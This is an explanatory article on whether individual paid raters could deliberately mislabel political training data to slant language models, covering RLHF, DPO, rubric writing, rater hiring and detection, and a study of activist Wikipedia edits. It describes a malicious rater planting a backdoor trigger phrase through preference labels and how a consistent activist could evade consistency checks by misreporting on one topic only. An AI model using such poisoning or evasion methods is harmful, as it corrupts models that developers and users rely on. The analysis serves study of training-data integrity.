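# Deliberate ideological misreporting by individual AI raters

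## What AI raters do and what counts as deliberate misreporting

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to write by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. It then reproduces whatever patterns the text contained, including falsehoods and insults, so companies correct it with further training, which relies partly on paid raters (also called annotators, labelers or tutors). Raters compare model answers, score them or write better ones, and the company uses the results to train or test the model. Some of the material is political, and a rater with strong views could record a dishonest judgement, hoping to push the model towards those views. Whether this would work depends first on what happens to the judgement after the rater submits it.

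### From one click to a changed model

A preference label records which of two answers a rater thinks is better. In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, Nathan Lambert explains that raters usually see a question or a longer conversation with two answers, which they compare on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The answers normally come from a recent version of the model being trained, because labels on an unrelated model's writing help less. Some scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties.

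Training commonly reduces a rater's mark on the scale to which of the two answers won, so a mark at the far end counts no more than a mild preference for the same answer. The winning answer isn't necessarily right, because it only has to beat the other answer, and both may be wrong.

Raters do not set the standard themselves. A company often buys labels from a vendor, and the two agree on written instructions, which are usually long and full of corner cases. The vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches. Lambert outlines a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the company expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the late ones.

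In the classic version, the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people's labels favour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank answers. Second, if several people ranked the same answers, the company combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, it trains a second model, called a reward model, to give winning answers higher scores than losing ones. The reward model can then score any answer, including those no person has read. Fourth, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rater's click therefore affects the main model only indirectly, by slightly changing the reward model.

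*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, an OpenAI study by Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that those reward models learn from millions of human judgements. The researchers compared a reward model trained on judgements from people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users with one trained on judgements from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first gave higher scores to answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, while the second put more weight on directness and factual discipline. Part of this difference arose because the two groups saw different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who the raters were. The study is still decent evidence that the leanings of a whole group reach the reward model, but it provides no evidence about a lone rater.

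A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a reward model. The company uses the same pairs to adjust the main model so that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. Lambert's *Lecture 6* works through the mathematics and shows that the adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the opposite way from the label. A rater who flips a label records the opposite of the preference an honest rater would give. If the model already ranked that pair correctly, the flipped label causes a larger adjustment than an honest label would have.

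### Writing, reviewing and attacking

AI raters' work includes writing training material as well as choosing between two answers. In *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, Josh Dzieza (2026) describes a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who took work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and drew up a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model it was, and the managers referred to its owner as "the client".

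These products enter training in different ways. The company trains the model to reproduce a written answer, without comparing it to a rival answer or putting it to a vote. A single written answer therefore gives a rater more influence than a single click does, though companies now get most such answers from other models.

A checklist, or rubric, affects training indirectly. Scale's *Rubrics as Rewards* describes a method in which the model writes answers to a question, an AI judge scores them against the checklist, and training immediately updates the model on the scores. A checklist for a museum-exhibit question might require engaging prose and exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, none of which is political. A line such as "mentions the effect on wages" in a checklist about immigration could be political, and it would affect the score of every answer the model tried for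 that question, whereas a preference label applies to only one pair of answers. Often an AI drafts the checklist, guided by an expert's reference answer, although Scale, which sells such data, presents the human's role as a promotion from labeler to designer of the criteria.

Reviewers affect training by choosing what to pass and what to send back. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that the company can find and fix faults. In the system card it published for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists this kind of adversarial testing, preference selection and safety evaluation as work it obtains through data platforms. Red-teamers' findings can also become training material. In Constitutional AI, an early Anthropic method, the model used written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to red-teamers' attacks, and the company then trained it on the rewritten answers.

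Some of this work is openly about politics. Khaleda Khan, a journalist who spent six months as a trainer at xAI, told the Reuters Institute for *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* that much of her job was tracing how the company's chatbot Grok reached its answers and correcting invented facts, especially on politics, crime and news. Nothing in her account suggests that she slanted any answers.

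### What no longer needs a rater

AI systems and simple programs have taken over much of this work. In *Lecture 7*, part of a 2026 course, Lambert says that AI-written feedback has become the default after some early argument over whether it worked. The feedback model receives a question, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that better fits the principles. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than a cent. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or check whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g.

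People still do some of the rating. According to Lambert, leading companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some research finds that the best mixture sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and model-generated data among Anthropic's sources. The exact balance in any current model is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person or an AI judge now settles most comparisons on questions like immigration levels, which have no answer key for a program to check. Where an AI judge does, influence shifts to the people who write its principles.

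### Three conditions

A label counts as deliberate misreporting when the rater knows it differs from their own judgement under the instructions and gives it in order to change the model. This excludes raters who misread the question, because they don't know that their label differs from their judgement, and raters who click at random to finish work early, because they aren't trying to change the model.

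The first condition is the awkward one, because "own judgement under the instructions" means different things in different projects. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a company can give its raters. They may answer as the designers would. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people the model will affect. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave raters the first role, and the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

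A rater who picked the answer friendlier to immigration because she favours immigration may well have been doing what the company asked in Anthropic's project. In OpenAI's, she would have been replacing the researchers' view with her own, and if she knew that and hoped to influence the model, she would have been misreporting. Coyne adds that many published instructions leave raters unsure which role they have. A rater who is given only the words "helpful, truthful, and harmless" has very little guidance to violate when she chooses between two accurate answers on immigration.

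A rater may also have no judgement to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot. Labels produced this way may be worthless as evidence of anyone's values, but they are not lies.

Economists' language gives a tidier definition, and it differs in an instructive way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a labeler $i$ with true preferences. Write $\mathcal{D}_i^*$ for the labels that follow those preferences, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ for labels that follow some false set, $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ for everyone else's labels, $\hat{\pi}$ for the model that training produces, and $J_i$ for how much labeler $i$ likes that model. The training method is strategyproof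 if, for every labeler, every false set of preferences and whatever the others do,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\hat{\pi}(\mathcal{D}_i^*, \mathcal{D}_{-i})\big)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i})\big)\right].$$

Under this definition, labelers cannot expect to get a model more to their own taste by labeling as though they were someone else. (A weaker version allows a gain of at most a small amount, ε.) The misreporter adopts a complete false set of preferences and labels from it throughout, rather than changing occasional answers after seeing them. The formula leaves out the company's instructions and defines truthful labeling as following the labeler's own taste. A rater who ignores an instruction to judge as the designers would, and labels by party instead, is therefore truthful by this standard but can still meet all three conditions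 above.

### Four raters, one question

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether the country should admit more immigrants. Answer A argues for admitting more and gives the objections one sentence. Answer B presents the case for each side at similar length. Raters have instructions to prefer the more balanced answer. Four raters label the pair, and it appears again a week later.

| Rater | Privately thinks better under the instructions | Records | Records a week later |
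|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | B | B | B |
| Sincerely biased | A | A | A |
| Careless | has not read them | A or B | A or B |
| Activist | B | A | A |

The sincerely biased rater favours immigration and believes A is the balanced answer, because she thinks the objections deserve about a sentence. The activist knows B is more balanced but chooses A because a model that gives answers like A would help the cause. Their records are identical. They differ only in which answer they consider more balanced, and only the rater knows that. The same problem would arise with an activist against immigration and a different pair of answers.

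Repeating the question exposes only careless raters, and not reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that such checks can detect missing opinions and careless work, but miss a rater who consistently interprets the criterion differently from everyone else. They are describing honest raters, but the checks miss a consistent activist for the same reason. Activists can make detection even harder by labelling honestly on cookery and computer code and misreporting only on immigration.

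Raters who score inconsistently are not necessarily careless. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers, for cases where a rater had seen two prompts with nearly the same meaning. The scores differed by 15 points or more in about a fifth of those cases, and about 27% of the raters had at least one difference that large. Carelessness can also produce a pattern. For example, a tired rater may always click the answer on the left, which shuffling the order would reveal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the broader possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically, rather than adding noise that cancels out.

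### What the rater wants

The activist wants to move the model towards a cause, so their false labels on the chosen topic have to consistently favour one side. They have no reason to mislabel anything else.

A rater protesting against AI itself has an easier task, since any wrong label on any subject will do. A rater can have reason to resent AI. Katya had lost her job to ChatGPT, and the prospect of training a model to do that job badly depressed her. But she liked the work once she had it and was sorry when the project ended, and none of the four journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed rejected AI outright. Their accounts suggest a possible motive but describe no sabotage. A protester who did act on that motive would meet all three conditions for deliberate misreporting, though the damage would look like generally poor quality rather than a political slant.

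The most common temptation is probably to skim. Bisma Farooq, another of the journalists, worked for a data company that paid by the task, so raters could earn more by working faster. A rater who skims may produce labels as wrong as the protester's, but is not trying to influence the model.

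## Three views on whether a rater with an agenda matters

People who worry about political slant in language models disagree about where it comes from. Some think raters carry their opinions into the model. Others think a single rater has little effect, because thousands of people share the work, follow written instructions and have their labels checked. Still others think the main influence comes from the people who write the instructions and choose the raters, the text a model learns from before rating starts, or honest raters who happen to think alike. Most well-known statements on the subject are about bias in general, and very few are about deliberate misreporting.

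### Raters as a route for ideology

The best-known statement comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether a model's bias could be separated from that of the company's employees. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he answered, "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters." When Fridman asked how OpenAI chose them, Altman said the company understood this part least well and was still working out how to select raters, verify that they were a representative sample, and use different raters in different places. He joked that nobody would want all the labels to come from students at elite American universities.

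Altman also said that RLHF works with "remarkably little data", much less than the first stage of training needs. This is probably the best argument for taking raters seriously. If a fairly small set of labels can change how a model talks to everyone, each label should matter far more than a sentence in the pretraining text. An activist who wanted to influence a model would therefore do better to label answers than to write blog posts that it might be trained on.

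But Altman was worried about who the raters were, and he didn't suggest that any of them lied. The representative sample he had in mind would reduce a slant that most raters share, but it would do nothing about misreporting. A representative sample of the public would also include some activists.

Altman's remark is also more than three years old. Even then, he thought GPT-4 was much less biased than its predecessor. He expected the lasting solution to be giving users more control, because no two people would agree that one model was unbiased on every topic. That month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly told Victor and McLaughlin, in *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism*, that "we made a mistake" by moving too slowly to let users customise the chatbot. The 2026 study of OpenAI's reward models by Sodhi and colleagues gives some support to Altman's worry about groups of raters, but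 not to a worry about one person.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues, lists three separate problems with the people who give feedback. Companies struggle to select representative raters, some raters hold harmful opinions, and individual raters can poison the data on purpose. The survey's example of poisoning draws on Anthropic's early work, in which raters could talk to the model about anything they liked. A malicious rater could keep bringing up a particular phrase and prefer the harmful answer each time. The model might then learn to behave badly whenever the phrase came up and normally otherwise, a hidden fault known as a backdoor.

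Casper and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how feasible these attacks are", but other researchers had shown that a similar attack could work with very few examples in instruction tuning, which trains a model on written answers. Casper and colleagues classed the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with it without replacing RLHF.

A backdoor is also easier to introduce than a political slant. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the malicious rater may label every example that contains it, leaving no honest labels to contradict theirs. An activist who cares about immigration wants to slant the answers users get to ordinary questions, and other raters will have labelled many examples of those. The example is therefore a better reason to worry about sabotage than about political persuasion.

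Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created an early web browser and supports Donald Trump, has made the most prominent claims that activists shape AI. In a June 2023 essay, he compared companies' rules for chatbots to content moderation on social media. Fortune (2023) reports his argument that governments and activists had imposed their views on social media platforms. In December 2024 he called the bias in AI "100% intentional". UnHerd (2024) quotes him as saying that "large sets of people in these companies" decide the policies, write them down and encode them into the systems. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a campaign site, paraphrases him as saying that many social media censors moved to AI to continue their work.

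Andreessen mentioned raters' work more directly in January 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he lists "all the human feedback training process" among open questions each worth a trillion dollars, and asks what exactly companies are training the models to do. He says the models then available had learned "the most extreme left-wing California politics". He also says the big models have used up most human-written text, so some companies now hire doctors and lawyers to write new training material by hand. That would give hired writers more influence, though he was discussing the technology's limits at that point, not politics.

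None of this describes a rater who misreports. Andreessen mainly criticizes employees who write policy, and the censors he is said to have mentioned would be doing what their new employers wanted. If he is right about the companies, a left-wing rater has no need to lie because the instructions already ask for the answers she prefers, and only a right-wing rater would have a reason to misreport.

A more recent complaint has a similar gap, because it concerns outside advisers and not people who label answers. Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, objects that three groups advising Anthropic on its election safeguards have received significant funding from left-leaning organisations, and that one partner in the programme has many people with activist experience on its advisory council. One of the three groups is a centre-right think tank, and Anthropic replied that it trains Claude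 to treat different political viewpoints equally.

### One person among thousands

No one as prominent as Altman or Andreessen argues for the opposite view, and the best case for it comes from descriptions of the work. In 2023 Google was paying thousands of contractors, some as little as $14 an hour, to assess answers from its chatbot Bard. Desmond's *In the Trenches of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* summarises what they told Bloomberg. They worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture and heard nothing directly from Google. They compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and relevance, judged whether the answers contained verifiable evidence, and screened them for offensive content. They did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went.

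An activist working as a rater would face many obstacles. Thousands of other people also label, and the activist doesn't choose the questions. The instructions list the qualities to judge, and political agreement isn't one of them. The activist can't see whether a label reached a model or changed it, and so can't learn which tactics work. The millions of judgements behind OpenAI's reward models, the shift to AI judges and the review of raters' work make the task harder still.

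This view is compatible with almost everything Altman said. Raters as a group may well slant a model, and the company should choose them carefully, but it doesn't follow that any one rater can slant it. Altman's "remarkably little data" is small compared with pretraining data, but may still be far more than one person could label.

Desmond's account also contains the main reasons for doubt. The contractors compared one pair of answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, so openly political material reached ordinary raters. They had minimal training and tight deadlines, and they screened for offensive content using their own knowledge or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. A reviewer can open a link to see whether it supports a claim, but can't so easily show that a rater was wrong to call one answer on Florida's ban more helpful than another. Desmond reaches a less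 reassuring conclusion, quoting Brookings researchers who say that raters "will inevitably have their own biases".

### Influence from other people and other stages

Fridman also suggested to Altman that a company's employees could affect a model's bias. Altman agreed "100%" and said OpenAI tried to avoid San Francisco's groupthink but found the AI field's groupthink harder to escape. Employees choose the raters and tell them what to look for, so employees' opinions can influence a model even when the raters label honestly.

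Casper and colleagues describe the raters used by two companies. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it selected raters partly for their agreement with researchers' judgements. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34. At Anthropic, 68% of the raters hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white. The raters differed from the general population, but these figures don't show in which direction that shifted the models. Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", and wrote in 2023 that nobody had published research on its effects.

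Companies can influence a model's politics in ways that a rater acting alone cannot. They can give openly political instructions. xAI told its tutors to look out for "woke ideology", according to internal documents described in BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. Companies can also change what a model may discuss. Meta said it made Llama 4 less biased partly by letting it answer more divisive questions, as Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* reports.

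Others blame the text that models are first trained on. Meta has said that too much of the training data is liberal. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, complained in June 2025 of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. He proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Musk and Meta both have a commercial interest in presenting their products as less biased than their rivals', so their diagnoses are weak evidence on their own.

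*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The base version had only gone through pretraining, while the Instruct version had also gone through RLHF. Tam gave both 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political. The base version often took a side, though not always the same one. It continued a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version gave balanced summaries on the political prompts.

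Tam also examined the model's internal activity, using a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Earlier work had found this direction in the Instruct version using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Across all 84 prompts, scores along it ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base version but only from −0.011 to 0.388 in the Instruct version. Because the direction came from the Instruct version, the base version's scores don't measure partisanship directly, but the change in spread is still informative. Five internal features linked to political content were active on some prompts in the base version and on none in the Instruct version. Tam could still push the Instruct version towards partisan text by altering its internal activity, so RLHF seems to have disconnected the partisan material from the answers without removing it.

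This fits the idea that the politics comes from pretraining and that RLHF as a whole pushed this model towards neutrality, but it doesn't settle whether raters are harmless. If the partisan material is still there, an activist would only have to weaken the model's tendency to give both sides, not teach it any politics. That might take fewer labels, but the experiment didn't test this because Tam altered the model's internals, not its labels.

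Tam's result also seems to conflict with studies cited by Casper and colleagues, in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. The form of the test may partly explain this. In many studies, a model has to agree or disagree with political statements, which rules out a balanced answer, while Tam's unfinished sentences allowed one. The studies also covered different models. Tam lists raters' preferences, pretraining data and the training process itself as possible origins of a left-leaning bias, but doesn't choose between them.

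The remaining possibility is that honest raters share similar opinions. Built In's *Is Your Chatbot Really ‘Woke’?* makes the general point that AI reflects "human bias — not political intent". Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't reduce a shared bias. If a thousand raters each lean slightly left, their average leans equally far left. One activist among a thousand neutral raters moves the average by only a thousandth of the activist's slant. On these assumptions, sincere bias matters far more than misreporting, though misreporting matters more if only a handful of people label the topic the activist cares about.

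### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement depends largely on four questions of fact.

1. Do committed people seek rating work, and can they get it? Strong opinions are common, but wanting to spend weeks comparing chatbot answers in order to spread them may not be. Selecting people who agree with the researchers could keep some activists out, unless they hide their views or already share the researchers' own.

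2. How much can a small share of the labels do? Altman's small dataset and Google's thousands of contractors pull in opposite directions here. The total number of raters matters less than how many of them label the activist's topic, and how strongly training responds to a few consistent labels.

3. How much freedom do instructions and review leave? A rater who must check whether a source supports a claim has little room to cheat. One who must say which of two accurate answers on abortion is "more helpful" has a lot.

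4. Would anyone notice? A lone activist among neutral raters should disagree with them unusually often on one subject, which a company could look for. Raters who sincerely share a slant would agree with one another and look reliable, and an activist who joined them and pushed the same way would look reliable too.

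## Whether committed people seek rating work and can get it

In 2026 an activist who wanted to become a rater could easily find somewhere to apply, because the data companies that recruit raters for model developers are always hiring. Getting onto a project related to the activist's cause is much harder. Raters who have explained why they do this work mostly mention money.

### Getting hired

Katya, the former content marketer in Dzieza's article, found the work through a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting jobs at $45 an hour or more. The advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. None of these steps would normally reveal that a recruit wanted to promote a cause, although xAI has faced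 a claim that it screened its tutors by their politics.

Data companies have no reason to limit the number of interviews an AI conducts. Hiring too many people costs them nothing, because raters are officially independent contractors to whom the companies owe nothing between tasks. Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard about the company from a colleague who had posted one of its links in a Facebook group for the Writers Guild of America. Members of a campaign group could share links in the same way.

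Companies select mainly for expertise. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms that offer specialised professionals $100 an hour or more. Some recruitment targets particular groups. OpenAI was reportedly working with music students at Juilliard and with former investment bankers (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025).

Red-teaming jobs also appear on ordinary job boards. Welo Data, which says it has hundreds of thousands of contributors, has advertised for people to write prompts that test a model across several safety categories and to record how much effort it took to break the model. Cohere, which builds language models, has offered $45 an hour for a job that involved both ranking answers and writing adversarial examples.

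The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, or roughly $130 each. Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* claims "millions" of experts on its platform. If that means at least two million, no more than about 1.5% are working at any one time. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza says is not unusual. A patient applicant with a good degree would probably find a job somewhere, and in a group of 50 applicants, several would very likely get work.

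### Reaching the right subject

Once hired, a rater has little say over what to work on. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. That project involved grading chatbot conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. A rater who wanted to change a model's answers on immigration would have had little opportunity to do so on that project.

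Many tasks have no political content. Darius Osborne, one of the journalists in the Reuters Institute article, checked AI-generated material for Meta, looking for visual errors and inappropriate content. Lindsay, a graphic designer whom Dzieza interviewed, tagged Instagram videos, as did about 5,000 other people on the same project. Ernest, a former online tutor, marked, to the millisecond, when speakers in recordings started and stopped talking.

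AI companies decide which subjects need work, and often change their minds. Dzieza describes a typical sequence, in which nobody asks the workers what they would like to work on. A company discovers that its model is weak on chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the job pauses while the company checks how the batch affects the model. The company may then ask for something slightly different, restrict the work to organic chemists, move to another vendor or stop altogether.

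Raters also compete for tasks within a project. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead and everyone jumped on them "like piranhas". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

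Suppose that one project in 20 dealt with politics and that vendors assigned projects at random. Someone who got three projects, as Katya did, would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one political project, and it might well concern an issue other than the one they cared about. The true share of political projects isn't public, but the example roughly illustrates how much time a committed generalist could spend on other work.

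Managers hide the client's name from workers, and contracts forbid workers who discover it from telling anyone, including their colleagues. Workers are so afraid of breaking these agreements that they invent a second codename for a project that already has one, such as "Poe" for "Raven". This secrecy may not deter an activist who cares what AI models in general tell people, but it would make it hard for a group of activists to work out whether its members were labelling for the same model.

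The monitoring software wouldn't stop them either. Chris, a television writer, worked under Insightful, a program that timed him to the second and recorded what he did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Chris sometimes switched it off and worked unpaid to appear faster. Another worker switched it off to get help from ChatGPT, although data companies forbid this. Such software detects idleness and some forms of cheating, but a dishonest preference label takes no longer to record than an honest one, so timing wouldn't reveal it.

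Speed does matter indirectly. Chris saw people report that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task and disappear from the project by the next day. An activist would have to do a lot of unrelated work quickly and well to still be on the project when a useful question came up.

### Where the work comes closer to a cause

Some advertisements name the subject of the work, which would make it much easier for an activist to find a relevant project. One recent opening was titled "Safety Project — Election Neutrality". Staff jobs can offer a similar opportunity. Khaleda Khan, for example, corrected Grok's answers on politics and crime in her job at xAI.

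Calls for subject experts may suit committed people even better. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Dzieza found listings for wildlife-conservation scientists and police sergeants. Many people enter these professions because they care about the subject, and the AI company is paying for the judgement they have formed at work. An expert project may also have few participants, which would increase each person's topic share (the fraction of the labels on one topic that the person supplies).

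Expert work doesn't always call for political opinions, though. In one type of Mercor project, groups of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a team in their own profession and produce a hundred or more documents about an invented scenario, such as a mining company considering whether to build data centres. A civil rights attorney could spend weeks on such a project without having to say how far anti-discrimination law should go.

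A committed rater might not need to misreport if the work called for her views. Suppose she thinks that courts read a discrimination statute too narrowly, and she writes a checklist that rewards a broader reading. If she believes the broader reading is the better legal answer, this is sincere bias at most. It would be deliberate misreporting only if she thought the checklist rewarded bad legal answers.

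A small company can give one person far more influence. Bettina Blass, a German freelance journalist, answered a LinkedIn post from the start-up tisix.io and spent a year and a half on a tool that turns press releases, police alerts and community notices into news articles. She wrote the rules the AI followed. Someone with strong opinions about policing could have more influence in that job than by labelling thousands of pairs of answers, though only over one tool. In her interview with the Reuters Institute, Blass describes teaching the tool conventions such as the inverted pyramid, in which a news story begins with the most important facts, and nothing in the interview suggests that she aimed to slant its articles.

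### Why people take the work

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the main groups who do the better-paid work: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and artists, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. Futurism (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes Mercor's recruits as desperate job-seekers. Axios reports that many workers are betting that experience in training AI will keep them employable as automation spreads.

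Individual accounts are consistent with this. Chris lost a regular job to ChatGPT and told Dzieza that AI training was his only source of income. Mimi, a single mother, needed the money. Khan had spent four or five months looking for entry-level work in the media before her brother sent her xAI's advertisement. Farooq joined Invisible Technologies, another data company, to pay her bills, and Osborne wanted enough stability to keep freelancing. A few people do well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

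Pay at the lower end is poor. Workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

None of these accounts describes anyone who took the work to promote a cause. Lindsay comes closest. She told Dzieza that she hates generative AI and thinks it has no place in the creative industries, but she had lost 85% of her usual work and needed to pay the rent. "I swallowed my hatred and signed up," she said.

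This absence is decent evidence that ideological recruits are uncommon, but very weak evidence that there are none. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers. Even if they had been a random, candid sample of 30, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that activists made up less than roughly one in ten workers. They weren't a random sample, and someone secretly trying to slant a model would have good reason not to tell a reporter. If one in a thousand of Mercor's 30,000 contractors had joined for a cause, there would be 30 of them.

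Many raters worry about AI's effects on society. In the same survey, 74% were concerned about its contribution to disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. About half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. These worries could lead a rater to sabotage the work, but they could equally make a rater more careful about accuracy. The survey doesn't link them to any dishonest labels.

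Someone who took the job to pay rent, not to advance a cause, might still decide to help their own side when a question about abortion or farming comes up. This takes almost no extra effort, since they are already doing the task. Workers who need the money might be deterred if they suspect that unusual labels could get them dismissed. Opportunists of this kind seem more plausible than infiltrators who endure weeks of unrelated tasks, though there is no direct count of either.

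### Editing Wikipedia instead

Some committed people openly influence training data. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on fast-food chains, politicians and related subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles, including those on McDonald's, the late US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the study discloses its authors' links to animal welfare research organisations.

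Wikipedia is attractive because model developers commonly include it in pretraining data and often give it extra weight. The researchers tested whether the edits affected how small Llama models from Meta handled animal welfare. They ran three tests, using 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. For example, one animal welfare question asked about a supermarket's policy on animals, while a general question asked how many stores it had.

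The first test used TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. TrackStar calculates how training on a document and training on a question would each change the model's internal settings, then scores how similar the two changes are. The researchers took 36 of the activists' sections on animal welfare and paired each with another section from the same article, such as one on company history. If subject made no difference, half of the highest-scoring sections would come from each set. The activists' sections made up 68% of the top five for animal welfare questions. For general questions they made up 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

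This result is less surprising than it may sound, because it means that text and questions about animal welfare push a model in similar directions. However, the comparison within each article rules out the possibility that the activists just picked popular pages or wrote better prose.

The second test came closer to cause and effect. The researchers further trained Llama 3.2 1B on 118 sections containing the group's edits and 118 random passages from elsewhere in Wikipedia. A method called MAGIC then worked backwards through the training to estimate how much worse the model would predict a given question's text if one document had been missing. For a document $d$ and a question $q$, the quantity of interest is

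$$\Delta(d,q) = L(q;\,\theta_{-d}) - L(q;\,\theta),$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $\theta$ the model trained on everything and $\theta_{-d}$ the model trained without $d$. A large positive value means that the document helped.

The researchers repeated the procedure with the documents in five different random orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions all came from the activists' edits. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten did, as chance would predict. The average difference in influence between the edits and the random passages was 6 to 30 times larger on the animal welfare questions than on the general ones. A small average difference on the general questions was still statistically significant in four of the five runs, so Brazilek and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the edits had no effect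 on unrelated questions.

Specific facts had more influence than opinions. The edits that repeatedly ranked near the top included one on a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from caged hens and an animal welfare organisation's criticism of the group's slow progress, and one on a politician's record on a state ballot measure about confining farm animals. Scorecards and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

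For the third test, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the animal welfare sections and another on the random passages. They measured perplexity, which is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text, or token, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

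| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the activists' edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy became better at predicting the kind of text it had trained on. Brazilek and colleagues describe the animal welfare text in this test as held out from training, but in their methods they describe testing each model on the same two sets of sections used for training. If they did test on the training sections, part of the improvement could come from memorisation.

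The researchers acknowledge that all three tests measured influence on a model's predictions, not on what a chatbot says in conversation. A model can get better at predicting sentences about caged hens and still give users the same opinion of them. The study also didn't compare the activists' text with animal welfare text by other writers, so it can't show whether the influence came from the activists' framing or from the subject itself.

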